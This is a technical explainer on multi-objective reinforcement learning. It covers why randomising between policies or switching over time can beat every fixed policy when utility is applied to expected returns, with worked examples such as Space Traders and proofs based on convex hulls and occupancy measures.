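# Randomising between policies and switching over time when utility is applied to expected returns

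## What does it mean to apply utility to expected returns?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. In its standard form, the agent tries to maximise the expected total of a single reward. But many problems have more than one objective. A dam operator, for example, wants hydroelectric power, water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding. An engineer can combine these into one reward by trial and error, but Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argue that the engineer then makes trade-offs that someone else should be making. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate reward for each objective and uses a utility function to turn the totals into a single score.

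One common choice is to apply the utility function to the expected total for each objective. If the function favours balance between objectives, an agent that picks at random between two policies, or changes policy over time, can outscore every policy that always responds to the same situation in the same way. This cannot happen in single-objective reinforcement learning. The score is based on averages over many runs, so any single run may look quite different.

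### Rewards, returns and value vectors

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. For the dam, the state is the water level, the action is how much water to release, and the probabilities describe the rainfall. In the multi-objective version, every reward is a vector. For example, one day's release might earn (3, 1), meaning three units of power and one of irrigation.

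A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an episode is one run of a policy from the starting state. The return R of an episode adds up its reward vectors, with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later, so a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Discounting applies to each objective separately. For example, at γ = 0.9, a two-step episode with rewards (3, 1) and then (0, 2) has the return (3, 2.8).

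Returns differ between episodes because the weather is random and the policy's choices may be too. The value vector of a policy is its expected return, V = E[R], where E is the average over this randomness. A policy that returns (4, 0) half the time and (0, 2) the other half has the value vector (2, 1), although no episode returns (2, 1).

With one objective, the values of any two policies are either equal or in a definite order. With several objectives, each policy's value is a vector, and two vectors may have no definite order. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so (5, 3) dominates (5, 2). Neither of (5, 2) and (4, 6) dominates the other, so choosing between them requires deciding how much of one objective is worth giving up for the other. The utility function u captures this decision by assigning one number to each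 vector. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) require little of u beyond monotonicity, meaning that a gain on one objective, with no loss on the others, must never lower the utility.

### Before or after averaging

Averaging the returns and then applying the utility function u gives u(E[R]), the utility of expected returns, which the literature calls "scalarised expected returns" (SER). Applying u to each episode's return and then averaging gives E[u(R)], the expected per-episode utility, which is called "expected scalarised returns" (ESR).

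The two criteria can disagree about which policy is better. Take u(x₁, x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂, which ranks vectors by the product of their entries. Policy A tosses a fair coin and returns either (9, 1) or (1, 9). Policy B always returns (4, 4), so it scores log 16 on both criteria. A's value vector is (5, 5), so A scores log 25 on expected returns and is better than B. But each of A's episodes scores only log 9, so B is better per episode. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) has a small two-step example with the same four scores, where an even mix of two actions is best on expected returns and a third, safe action is best per episode.

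Whether to apply utility before or after taking the expectation depends on the problem. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a company that processes large numbers of videos every day with a patient who is treated once. The company cares about its average power consumption, throughput and delay, so the utility of expected returns suits it. The patient gets only one outcome and has no use for an average over other patients. The right choice can also depend on the rules a system operates under. In an example from *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021), a power plant under a yearly cap on emissions can let pollution vary from day to day, while a plant that pays a fine for every day over the limit has to control its emissions daily.

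A year is a few hundred days rather than an expectation, so the first criterion fits only to the extent that this is enough for the average to settle. Mertens and colleagues state this assumption openly. They also describe a third order, in which the agent applies u to the reward at each step and adds up the results. This suits harms that happen in a single moment, such as damage to a car, where many light bumps do not amount to one severe crash.

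### Concave utility

A utility function is concave if the utility of a weighted average of two vectors is never lower than the same weighted average of their utilities. In symbols, for any vectors x and y and any λ between 0 and 1,

u(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≥ λu(x) + (1 − λ)u(y).

A linear function satisfies this inequality with equality. The interesting cases are functions for which it can be strict, so that a blend of two lopsided vectors has higher utility than the two vectors have on average.

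The simplest example is the minimum, u(x) = min(x₁, x₂), which depends only on the worst-performing objective. A less extreme example is the geometric mean, √(x₁x₂) for two objectives. Economists call it Nash social welfare, and Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a canonical measure of fairness between objectives. It ranks value vectors in the same order as the sum of logarithms in the coin-toss example. The minimum and the geometric mean both belong to the generalised p-means, which Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, use to cover a range of views about fairness. Setting p = 1 gives the plain average, p = 0 the geometric mean and p = −∞ the minimum. For the vector (9, 1) these are 5, 3 and 1, because the smallest entry counts for more as p falls.

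Only some threshold rules give concave utilities. Suppose the aim is to maximise the second objective while keeping the first at or above some level c. This can be written as a utility equal to x₂ when x₁ ≥ c and to minus infinity otherwise, which is concave because the average of two vectors that satisfy the constraint also satisfies it. Other threshold rules are not concave. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines one that counts how many objectives reach their thresholds. If both thresholds are 2, then (3, 0) and (0, 3) each reach one, but their average, (1.5, 1.5), reaches none. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) represents a minimum requirement as a fixed payoff for reaching a target and nothing below it. This is not concave either, because getting halfway to the target would have to earn at least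 half the payoff, and it earns nothing.

For a concave u, the expected per-episode utility of a policy never exceeds the utility of its expected return. This is Jensen's inequality, and the coin toss above is an example, where the two values are log 9 and log 25. For a convex u the inequality is reversed, and the two criteria can still disagree about which policy is best. The power-plant paper gives an example with u(x) = x₁² + x₂². One lottery pays (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability, and the other pays (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) otherwise. The first has the higher utility of expected return, 18 against 12.02, but the second has the higher expected per-episode utility, 19.4 against 19, because of its rare large prize. The disagreement therefore comes from non-linearity in general, and whether u is concave or convex determines which of a policy's two scores is higher.

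### What a policy may depend on

Policies differ in how much they can consider when choosing an action. The table uses a state with two actions, a and b.

| Policy class | What the action depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | the state | always a |
| Per-step randomisation | the state, and a fresh random draw at every visit | toss a coin before each step |
| Mixture policy | the state, and one random draw before the first step | toss a coin once, then a for ever or b for ever |
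| Schedule | the state and the time step | a, b, a, b, … |
| History-dependent policy | anything observed so far, including past rewards | take the action that helps whichever objective is behind |

In the technical literature, a fixed policy is "stationary" (it ignores the time) and "deterministic" (it does not choose actions by chance). Randomising at each step makes a policy non-deterministic, and following a schedule makes it non-stationary. A mixture policy draws one of several fixed policies, called its base policies, at the start of an episode and follows it until the end. Each episode therefore contains only a or only b, whereas an agent that tosses a coin at every step, even with the same odds, produces episodes that mix the two. History-dependent policies form the widest class. They include steering, in which the agent switches between base policies according to the rewards it has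 already received.

### Why linear utility needs only fixed policies

Suppose the utility is a weighted sum, u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, or w·x for short. Then none of the more elaborate classes can improve on the best fixed policy. The argument, which Roijers and colleagues set out, takes three lines:

1. w·E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] = E[w·r₀ + γ(w·r₁) + γ²(w·r₂) + …], because a weighted sum passes through both an average and a sum.
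2. The right-hand side is the expected return in an ordinary MDP whose single reward at each step is w·r.
3. Every such MDP, if it has finitely many states and actions, has an optimal policy that is fixed.

The third line is a classical theorem about single-objective problems. A mixture or a schedule can match the best fixed policy but cannot do better than it.

When the utility is non-linear, the utility of a sum of rewards need not equal the sum of their utilities. Suppose the utility is the minimum of two objectives, and an agent receives (3, 0) and then (0, 3), with no discounting. The total is (3, 3), which has a utility of 3, but each reward has a utility of 0 on its own, so the separate utilities sum to 0. Roijers and colleagues make the same point with the Tchebycheff function, which measures how far a vector falls short of an ideal point. With that ideal at (3, 3), the total scores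 0, while the step-by-step scores sum to −3.03. The value of a reward therefore depends on what else the policy collects. Under the minimum, for example, more of the first objective raises the utility only if the policy has less of it than of the second. As a result, the Bellman equation, which works out the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it, no longer applies to the utility. Most standard algorithms rely on this equation.

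Skalse and Abate proved that choosing a different single reward cannot avoid this problem if the reward has to rank all policies as the multi-objective criterion does. Whenever some single reward achieves that, a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. For the minimum, no such reward exists, except in the degenerate case where one objective is the lowest under every policy. This requirement is strict because it covers the whole ranking, not only the policy at the top. The failure of line 1 removes the guarantee that fixed policies suffice under a non-linear utility, but a fixed policy may still be best, depending on the problem.

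### A problem with three actions

A very small problem, which Roijers and colleagues adapted from White's *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982), is enough to study the question. It has one state, to which the agent always returns, and three actions. Action a₁ gives a reward of (3, 0), a₂ gives (0, 3) and a₃ gives (1, 1). A fixed policy can only repeat one action forever, so there are three fixed policies. At γ = 0.9, the discounted return from a constant reward is ten times that reward.

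| Fixed policy | Reward at each step | Value vector | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| always a₁ | (3, 0) | (30, 0) | 0 |
| always a₂ | (0, 3) | (0, 30) | 0 |
| always a₃ | (1, 1) | (10, 10) | 10 |

None of the three Pareto-dominates another. But a linear utility whose weights sum to 1 would never select a₃, because a₃ always scores 10 and either a₁ or a₂ scores at least 15, whatever the weights. The environment is deterministic, so each fixed policy yields the same return in every episode, and the two criteria agree for these three policies. When the utility is the minimum, the best of the three policies is to take a₃ every time, which scores 10.

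## Why can a random choice between two policies beat every fixed policy?

The best fixed policy in the three-action problem scores 10 when utility is the minimum of the two expected returns. An agent can score 15 by tossing a fair coin before the first step to choose between taking a₁ forever and taking a₂ forever. Each of these policies scores 0 on its own, but the utility applies to the average of their returns, which is (15, 15).

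### The value of a mixture

Suppose a mixture policy follows π₁ with probability p and π₂ otherwise. Its value vector is the average of the two policies' value vectors, weighted by the chance of drawing each:

V = pV₁ + (1 − p)V₂

This holds in any environment, as long as the agent keeps to the policy it has drawn. Rădulescu and colleagues warn that mixing policies within an episode would probably lead to erratic behaviour.

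In the three-action problem, a mixture that selects always a₁ with probability p and always a₂ otherwise has the value vector (30p, 30(1 − p)). Both entries exceed 10 whenever p lies between 1/3 and 2/3, so the two policies don't have to be equally likely. Any such mixture Pareto-dominates always a₃, and its utility is at least as high under every monotonic utility function.

An agent can also draw from three or more policies. The value vectors of all possible mixtures form the convex hull of the fixed policies' value vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Here the hull is a triangle with corners at (30, 0), (0, 30) and (10, 10). Only the edge from (30, 0) to (0, 30) matters for choosing a policy, because every other point in the triangle is worse on both objectives than some point on this edge. In general, the useful part of the hull is its upper surface, the points that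 no other point in the hull Pareto-dominates.

Randomising can help even when the agent chooses only once. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from Chatterjee and colleagues (2006) in which the agent chooses left or right once and, from the next step on, incurs a cost of 1 per step on one objective or the other, forever. At γ = 0.9, the total discounted cost is (9, 0) or (0, 9). Choosing by coin toss gives an expected cost of (4.5, 4.5), which no deterministic policy can achieve. If the goal is to minimise the larger of the two expected costs, the coin toss reduces it from 9 to 4.5.

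### No policy lies outside the hull

An agent cannot reach a value vector outside the hull, even if it does more than mix fixed policies, such as changing its behaviour over time or keeping track of its rewards. Let v be the value vector of any policy, and suppose that v lies outside the hull.

1. There are finitely many fixed policies, so their hull is a polygon, or the equivalent shape in more dimensions. A straight line (or plane) then separates v from it. This means that some weights w satisfy w·v > w·V for the value vector V of every fixed policy.
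2. Consider the single-objective problem whose reward at each step is w·r. In that problem, the policy with value vector v has a higher expected return than every fixed policy.
3. This is impossible, because every such problem has an optimal policy that is fixed.

So v lies in the hull, and some mixture has the same value vector. Roijers and colleagues give a version of this argument for the upper surface in Corollary 2 of their survey. They conclude that a planner who allows random policies needs to compute only the fixed policies that are best for some weighted sum, and can build everything else by mixing them.

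In the three-action problem, the two entries of each reward add up to at most 3, so the two entries of any value vector add up to at most 30. That makes the smaller entry at most 15, so no policy of any kind can do better than the even mixture.

The proof requires every objective to have the same discount factor. Most of the literature assumes this, as *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. If the discount factors differ, a weighted sum of the rewards no longer defines an ordinary single-objective problem, and the conclusion can fail. Suppose one action gives a reward of (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), with discount factors of 0.5 for the first objective and 0.9 for the second. Repeating one action forever yields (2, 0) or (0, 10), and an even mixture of the two yields (1, 5). But an agent that takes the first action once and the second from then on gets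 (1, 9), far above the hull.

### Where the result comes from

Roijers and colleagues credit both the mixture policy and Corollary 2 to Vamplew, Dazeley, Barker and Kelarev (2009), who built mixtures for episodic tasks from fixed policies learned with weighted sums. The 2009 paper brought the idea into multi-objective reinforcement learning as a practical tool, but much of the mathematics was older. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to work on constrained problems, in which an agent maximises one objective subject to limits on others. Feinberg and Shwartz proved in 1995 that the achievable value vectors form a convex set when policies may change over time. Mannor and Shimkin published algorithms in 2004 that relied on mixtures of deterministic policies.

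Randomising at every step, instead of drawing one policy at the start, can also reach points between the vertices. Wakuta (1999), in *A note on the structure of value spaces*, proved that if the values of some fixed policies generate a face (an edge or flat side) of the set of achievable values, then every point on that face is the value of a per-step randomisation of those policies. This gives a different proof that fixed policies are sufficient as building blocks.

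Lu and colleagues proved that the value vectors of all stationary stochastic policies form a convex set. This set includes the value vectors of the fixed policies, so randomising at each step can also reach every point in their convex hull. Lu and colleagues report that researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set had an irregular shape.

### Which policies to mix

If we add a fourth action, a₄, with a reward of (2, 2), always taking a₄ gives the value vector (20, 20). The upper surface now has two edges, one from (30, 0) to (20, 20) and one from (20, 20) to (0, 30). The straight line between the value vectors for always taking a₁ and always taking a₂ runs below both edges.

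Suppose we want to maximise the second objective while keeping the first at 25 or more. Mixing "always a₁" with "always a₂" at odds of five to one gives (25, 5). Mixing "always a₁" with "always a₄" at even odds gives (25, 10). The second mixture is better because its base policies are adjacent, meaning the line between them is part of the upper surface. Roijers and colleagues warn in a footnote that mixing non-adjacent policies is suboptimal.

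A mixture can lie on the upper surface only if all its base policies are joint best for the same weights. Every point on the upper surface is the best point in the hull for some weights w. A mixture's weighted score is the average of its base policies' weighted scores, so it can equal the maximum only if each of theirs does. Always a₁ and always a₄ are joint best when the first objective counts double, with 60 points each against 30 for always a₂. Always a₁ and always a₂ tie only when the objectives count equally, and then they score 30 each against 40 for always a₄. The same test works with three or more objectives, where the policies to mix are the vertices of a single face. The number of policies a mixture needs depends on the number of objectives.

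### Better than the average and better than the best

Concavity explains only part of the gain from mixing. By Jensen's inequality, a mixture of two policies is worth at least as much as the two policies are worth on average. But the better policy is also worth at least that average, so the inequality does not show whether the mixture is worth more than the better policy.

The geometric mean illustrates this in the original three-action problem. The table shows mixtures of always choosing a₁, which scores 0, and always choosing a₃, which scores 10.

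| Chance of always a₁ | Value vector | Average utility of the parts | Utility of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 10) | 10 | 10 |
| 1/4 | (15, 7.5) | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| 1/2 | (20, 5) | 5 | 10 |
| 3/4 | (25, 2.5) | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| 1 | (30, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Jensen's inequality holds in every row, and in the three middle rows it is strict. But only the mixture with a 1/4 chance of always a₁ beats always a₃. (An even mixture of always a₁ and always a₂ would be better still, at 15.)

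A mixture can beat every fixed policy only if the point of highest utility in the hull is not the value vector of a fixed policy. Every vertex is the value vector of a fixed policy, so the optimum must lie away from the vertices. That condition is not sufficient, because a fixed policy's value vector can also lie away from the vertices. For example, if the problem had an action with a reward of (1.5, 1.5), repeating it would yield (15, 15), and the coin would be unnecessary.

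A policy without any randomness can have a value vector in the middle of the hull. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies problems with long-run average costs and describes each policy by its occupancy measure, which in this setting is the share of time the policy spends taking each action in each state. It proves that, under a standard condition on the environment, the vertices of the set of occupancy measures are exactly the fixed policies. A value vector reduces the occupancy measure to one number per objective, and many different occupancy measures can give the same numbers, so a vertex of that set may not be a vertex of the hull.

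With a linear utility, as with a single objective, mixing never helps. Feinstein and colleagues explain intuitively that, with a single objective, the expected result of a random action in each state is an average of the individual actions' results, so it cannot exceed the best of them. With a convex utility, mixing can hurt, because the mixture is worth at most the average of its parts. With a concave utility, mixing gains nothing if a vertex is already the best point. For example, once a₄ is available, always taking it scores 20 under the minimum, and no mixture scores higher.

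That last case depends on a₄ being perfectly balanced. If its reward were (2.2, 1.9) instead, always taking it would yield (22, 19) and score 19. Switching to always a₂ in one episode out of eleven would change the value vector to (20, 20) and raise the score by one point, from 19 to 20. In the original problem, mixing raised the score by five points, from 10 to 15. So mixing tends to help less when some fixed policy is already close to balanced.

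A gain is also possible without concavity. Take the rule from Skalse and Abate that counts how many objectives reach their thresholds, and set both thresholds to 12. Always a₁ and always a₂ each reach one threshold and always a₃ reaches none, but the even mixture, at (15, 15), reaches both. (With thresholds of 20 it would reach neither, which is the kind of loss that concavity rules out.)

### A proposition about fair policies

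Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that stochastic policies can be fairer than deterministic ones. They measure fairness with the generalised Gini welfare function, a concave function that gives the largest weight to the smallest entry of the value vector. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, (30, 0) scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 30 = 6, and (10, 10) scores 10. In Proposition 8.3, they state that some stochastic policy scores at least as high as every deterministic policy.

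This is true, but it does not show that randomising helps. The proposition would hold even if randomness were useless, because a deterministic policy is a stochastic policy with probabilities of 0 and 1.

The proof combines Jensen's inequality with the claim that some mixture of deterministic policies has an average welfare at least as high as that of the best deterministic policy. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so this claim holds only if every policy in the mixture is itself a best deterministic policy. In the three-action problem with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the only best fixed policy is always a₃, which scores 10, so the proof allows no other mixture of the three fixed policies. It excludes the even mixture of always a₁ and always a₂, which scores 15, because those two policies average only 6. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the proof does allow this mixture, because always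 a₁ and always a₂ happen to tie for best at 12. Jensen's inequality then guarantees that the mixture scores at least 12, and it actually scores 15.

In another proposition, Siddique and colleagues state that at least one policy that is best for some weighted sum of the objectives has the highest possible welfare. This is correct if mixtures count as policies, but the three-action problem is a counterexample if only fixed policies count, because the only candidates are then always a₁ and always a₂, each with welfare 6. The proof finds a best policy for each ordering of the weights separately, but different orderings may have different best policies. In this problem, always a₁ is best if the first objective has the larger weight, and always a₂ is best if the second does.

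Their broader conclusion that randomness can improve fairness is still right, as the three-action problem shows. They also report that a learning algorithm with random action choice achieved higher welfare than its deterministic counterparts in experiments, including a simulation of sea otter and abalone conservation. These results are weaker evidence about mixing, because random action choice also changes how an algorithm explores during training.

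### Space Traders

The examples so far had only one real decision. In *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) designed a slightly richer problem, Space Traders, mainly to expose a weakness in common learning algorithms. A trader has to deliver a shipment to another planet and return with the payment. The two objectives are the probability of completing the mission and the time taken, counted as a negative reward.

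There are three ways to make each journey. The indirect route (I) always succeeds but takes 12 units of time on the way out and 10 on the way back. The direct route (D) takes 6 units out and 8 back, but pirates end the mission with probability 0.1, after 1 unit on the way out or 7 on the way back. Teleportation (T) takes no time and fails with probability 0.15.

Choosing one option for each journey gives nine fixed policies. Under DI, for example, the trader goes out directly and returns indirectly. The outward journey takes 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5 units on average. The trader then makes the return journey with probability 0.9, which adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 units on average, for an expected total of 14.5.

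| Policy | Probability of success | Expected time | 90 × success − time |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 1 | 22 | 68.0 |
| ID | 0.9 | 19.9 | 61.1 |
| IT | 0.85 | 12 | 64.5 |
| DI | 0.9 | 14.5 | 66.5 |
| DD | 0.81 | 12.61 | 60.3 |
| DT | 0.765 | 5.5 | 63.4 |
| TI | 0.85 | 8.5 | 68.0 |
| TD | 0.765 | 6.715 | 62.1 |
| TT | 0.7225 | 0 | 65.0 |

Five of the nine policies are not Pareto-dominated by another fixed policy: II, DI, TI, DT and TT. Of these, only II, TI and TT are on the upper surface of the hull.

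The trader wants to spend as little time as possible while succeeding in at least 88% of missions. Only II, ID and DI are reliable enough, and DI is the fastest of them. But Vamplew and colleagues point out that choosing TI with probability 0.65 and II with probability 0.35 gives the value vector (0.9025, −13.225). This is more reliable and faster than DI, whose value vector is (0.9, −14.5).

This mixture's reliability exceeds the 88% threshold. If q is the probability of drawing II, the mixture succeeds with probability 0.85 + 0.15q and takes 8.5 + 13.5q units of time on average. Setting the first expression equal to 0.88 gives q = 0.2. The best mixture therefore draws TI with probability 0.8 and II with probability 0.2, and takes 11.2 units on average, 3.3 fewer than DI. Of this saving, 1.5 units come from the shape of the hull, because a mixture with q = 1/3 is exactly as reliable as DI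 but takes 13 units. The other 1.8 units come from reducing reliability to 88%, which is possible because a mixture's reliability, unlike a fixed policy's, can be adjusted continuously.

The last column of the table proves that 11.2 is the minimum. It is a weighted sum of the two objectives, and no fixed policy scores above 68 on it, so no policy of any kind does. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.88 or more must therefore take at least 90 × 0.88 − 68 = 11.2 units on average. TI and II are the two policies that reach 68, which confirms that they are the right ones to mix. TT and II are not adjacent, and mixing them to reach 88% would take about 12.5 units. (The formula in the paper requires a success rate strictly above 0.88. Under that version, mixtures can come as close to 11.2 as desired without reaching it.)

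Vamplew and colleagues doubt that such a variable policy suits every application, and they still look for the best deterministic policy. TI succeeds in only 85% of missions, so the trader could not use it if every mission needed an 88% chance of success.

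## How much randomness is needed, and when must it happen?

The best policy in Space Traders is to choose randomly between TI and II once, before the trader sets out. An agent can also make a new random choice at every step. With discounting, both methods reach the same value vectors, but usually with different probabilities. Neither method needs much randomness. With two objectives, for example, a mixture needs at most two base policies to do as well as possible.

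### Staying or leaving

In the three-action problem, an agent that tosses a fair coin before every step to choose between a₁ and a₂ earns (1.5, 1.5) per step on average, or (15, 15) in total, the same as an agent that tosses once at the start. The same odds work for both methods because the problem has only one state, so no action affects what the agent can do later.

The odds change when an action has lasting consequences. Suppose an agent starts in state A, where it can stay or leave permanently for state B. Staying earns (1, 0). Leaving earns (0, 1), and so does every later step in B. At γ = 0.9, always staying has the value vector (10, 0) and leaving at once has (0, 10), so an even mixture of the two has (5, 5).

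An agent that tosses a fair coin at every visit to A will probably leave within a few steps. The expected discounted number of times it stays is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5² + 0.9² × 0.5³ + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.91. Its value vector is therefore (0.91, 9.09), and its utility, the minimum of the two values, is 0.91 instead of 5.

To match the even mixture, the agent has to leave A with probability 1/11 at each visit. An episode of always staying contributes 10 discounted visits to A, and an episode of leaving at once contributes 1. The even mixture produces these episodes equally often, so the agent leaves on one discounted visit in 11. As a check, a leaving probability of 1/11 gives 1/(1 − 0.9 × 10/11) = 5.5 discounted visits to A. The agent stays on 10/11 of them, or 5, which matches the mixture's average of 10/2 = 5.

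### Every policy has a per-step equivalent

The same counting works in general. The occupancy measure ν(s, a) of a policy is the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s:

ν(s, a) = P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γP(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ²P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

The value vector is the sum of the rewards r(s, a), each multiplied by ν(s, a). Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same value vector, whatever the rewards are.

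The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses this fact to prove that per-step randomisation can match any policy, even one that depends on the whole history. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a single discount factor γ < 1 and a given starting distribution μ.

1. Take any policy π with occupancy measure ν, and let ν(s) be the sum of ν(s, a) over all actions, which is the discounted number of visits to s. Define a new policy π′ that chooses action a in state s with probability

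   π′(a | s) = ν(s, a)/ν(s).

   In states that π never visits, π′ may do anything.

2. Every visit to s either happens at the start or follows a step from some state s′. So

   ν(s) = μ(s) + γ Σ ν(s′, a) P(s | s′, a),

   where the sum runs over all states s′ and actions a.

3. By the definition of π′, we can replace ν(s′, a) with ν(s′)π′(a | s′). This gives

   ν(s) = μ(s) + γ Σ ν(s′) P′(s | s′),

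   where P′ contains the transition probabilities under π′.

4. The discounted visits of π′ itself satisfy the same equations. If D(s) is the difference between the two policies' visits to s, then D(s) = γ Σ D(s′) P′(s | s′). Adding up absolute values over all states shows that the total size of D is at most γ times itself. Since γ < 1, D must be zero.

5. So π and π′ visit every state equally often and, by the definition of π′, take each action equally often there. Their value vectors are equal.

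For the even mixture in the stay-or-leave problem, ν(A, leave) = 0.5 and ν(A) = 5.5, so the formula again gives 1/11. A mixture is a policy, so the proof also applies to mixtures, which is why per-step randomisation can reach the whole convex hull, as Lu and colleagues found.

### The starting state and discounting

The per-step probabilities depend on where episodes start. The blog post illustrates this with two states, left and right. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns (0, 0), or move right, which earns (1, −1). In the right state, it can only stay, which earns (1, 1). The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts. The goal is to maximise the first objective while keeping the second at 0 or above.

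If every episode starts on the left, the agent can never move without lowering the second objective too far. If only three quarters of them do, the episodes that start on the right raise the second objective enough to allow some moves, and the best policy stays on the left with probability 2/3. It scores 0.5 on the first objective, whereas the best fixed policy scores 0.25. If at most half of the episodes start on the left, the agent can always move. The best policy therefore depends on the starting distribution, unlike in a single-objective problem, where one fixed policy is best for every starting distribution.

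Step 4 of the proof also needs discounting. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, note that the equivalence can fail for undiscounted total rewards. It still holds if, under every policy, the expected time to reach a state where rewards stop is finite.

A similar failure occurs with long-run averages. In the stay-or-leave problem, suppose we score each policy by its average reward per step over an infinite episode. The even mixture gets (0.5, 0.5). An agent that leaves A with any fixed positive probability at each step will eventually leave and then stay in B forever, so it gets (0, 1). An agent that never leaves gets (1, 0). If utility is the minimum of the two averages, every per-step policy scores 0 and the mixture scores 0.5.

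### From many draws to one

We can also go in the other direction, from per-step randomisation to a mixture. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, give a simple formula for a policy that randomises in one state y. For each action a, consider the version of the policy that always takes a in y. The mixture should draw this version with probability

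ν(y, a) / (discounted visits to y under that version).

The agent that tosses a fair coin at every visit to A stays about 0.91 times and leaves about 0.91 times, in discounted terms. An agent that always stays makes 10 discounted visits to A, and one that leaves at once makes 1. The equivalent mixture therefore chooses "always stay" with probability about 0.91/10, or 1/11, and "leave at once" with probability 10/11.

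For a policy that randomises in several states, Denardo and colleagues give an algorithm that lists fixed policies and the probability of drawing each. If the original policy uses m surplus actions, meaning actions beyond one for each state it visits, then m + 1 fixed policies are enough. They can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state.

Space Traders is a simple case because TI and II differ only in the outward journey, and the trader chooses that route once, at the start of the episode. Randomising that choice therefore uses the same probabilities as randomising between the whole policies, 0.8 for teleportation and 0.2 for the indirect route.

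These conversions preserve the value vector but not the distribution of episodes. If an agent tosses a coin at every visit to A, a second agent that makes a single draw can reproduce those episodes only if its base policies can count. For example, it could draw n with probability 1/2ⁿ and leave at the nth step.

Kuhn's theorem, a result from game theory, extends this idea to all policies. A policy is "pure" if it uses no randomness of its own, although it may depend on the whole history. Fixed policies, schedules and steering without random draws are all pure. According to the theorem, any policy that randomises along the way produces the same distribution of episodes as randomly drawing one policy from some collection of pure policies at the start and following it.

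Main and Randour (2025) point out in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* that replacing a policy that tosses a coin in every round forever requires a draw over uncountably many pure policies, infinitely many of which need infinite memory. Far fewer policies are enough if the draw only has to match the value vector.

### How many base policies?

With d objectives, a mixture never needs more than d + 1 base policies to reach a given value vector. This bound follows from Carathéodory's theorem, because value vectors are points in d-dimensional space, and any weighted average of such points is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them.

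In the three-action problem, for example, (13, 13) lies inside the triangle of achievable value vectors. Reaching it requires mixing all three fixed policies, with probabilities of 0.3 for always a₁, 0.3 for always a₂ and 0.4 for always a₃. But there is no reason to choose (13, 13), because (15, 15) is better on both objectives and requires only two policies.

Main and Randour prove that this saving is always possible. For any mixture, some mixture of at most d of its base policies is at least as good on every objective. It can be found by raising every entry of the original mixture's value vector by the same amount until any further increase would take it outside the convex hull of the base policies' value vectors. The resulting point lies on a face of the hull, or the hull itself is flat. In both cases, the point is a mixture of value vectors that lie in a space of at most d − 1 dimensions,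 so by Carathéodory's theorem at most d of them are needed.

So no monotonic utility function needs more than d base policies, but some need all d. For example, suppose there are d actions, each rewarding a different objective, and utility is the minimum of the expected returns. Any policy that never takes one of the actions then has a utility of 0.

A problem with K constraints has K + 1 objectives, counting the one to maximise, so it needs at most K + 1 base policies. The trader had one constraint, a success rate of 88%, and mixed two policies.

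### How many random draws?

Per-step randomisation is naturally measured by the number of surplus actions. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Ross, 1989) proves that, in problems with K constraints on long-run average costs, some optimal policy randomises in at most K states. The result assumes that every fixed policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. The stay-or-leave problem violates this assumption because an agent that always stays never leaves its starting state.

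In the discounted case, the bound follows from counting equations. The occupancy measure satisfies one linear equation for each state, as in step 2 of the proof, and each constraint adds one more linear condition. Finding the best occupancy measure is therefore a linear program, which has an optimal solution with no more positive entries than conditions. With N states and K constraints, that means at most N + K positive entries. If the policy visits every state, each state has at least one positive entry, so there are at most K actions beyond the first in each state.

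A policy with few surplus actions may still make many random draws, because it draws again each time it returns to the same state. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) proved in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* that this can be avoided. If some policy satisfies all M constraints, there is an optimal policy that acts as a fixed policy from some step onward. Before that step, it may randomise and change over time. Randomisation adds at most M actions in total, counted over all states and time steps, so any episode has at most M random draws. Changing over time also adds at most M actions.

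The stay-or-leave problem shows the difference. Suppose the aim is to maximise the second objective while keeping the first at 5 or more. The best value vector is then (5, 5), and at least three policies reach it.

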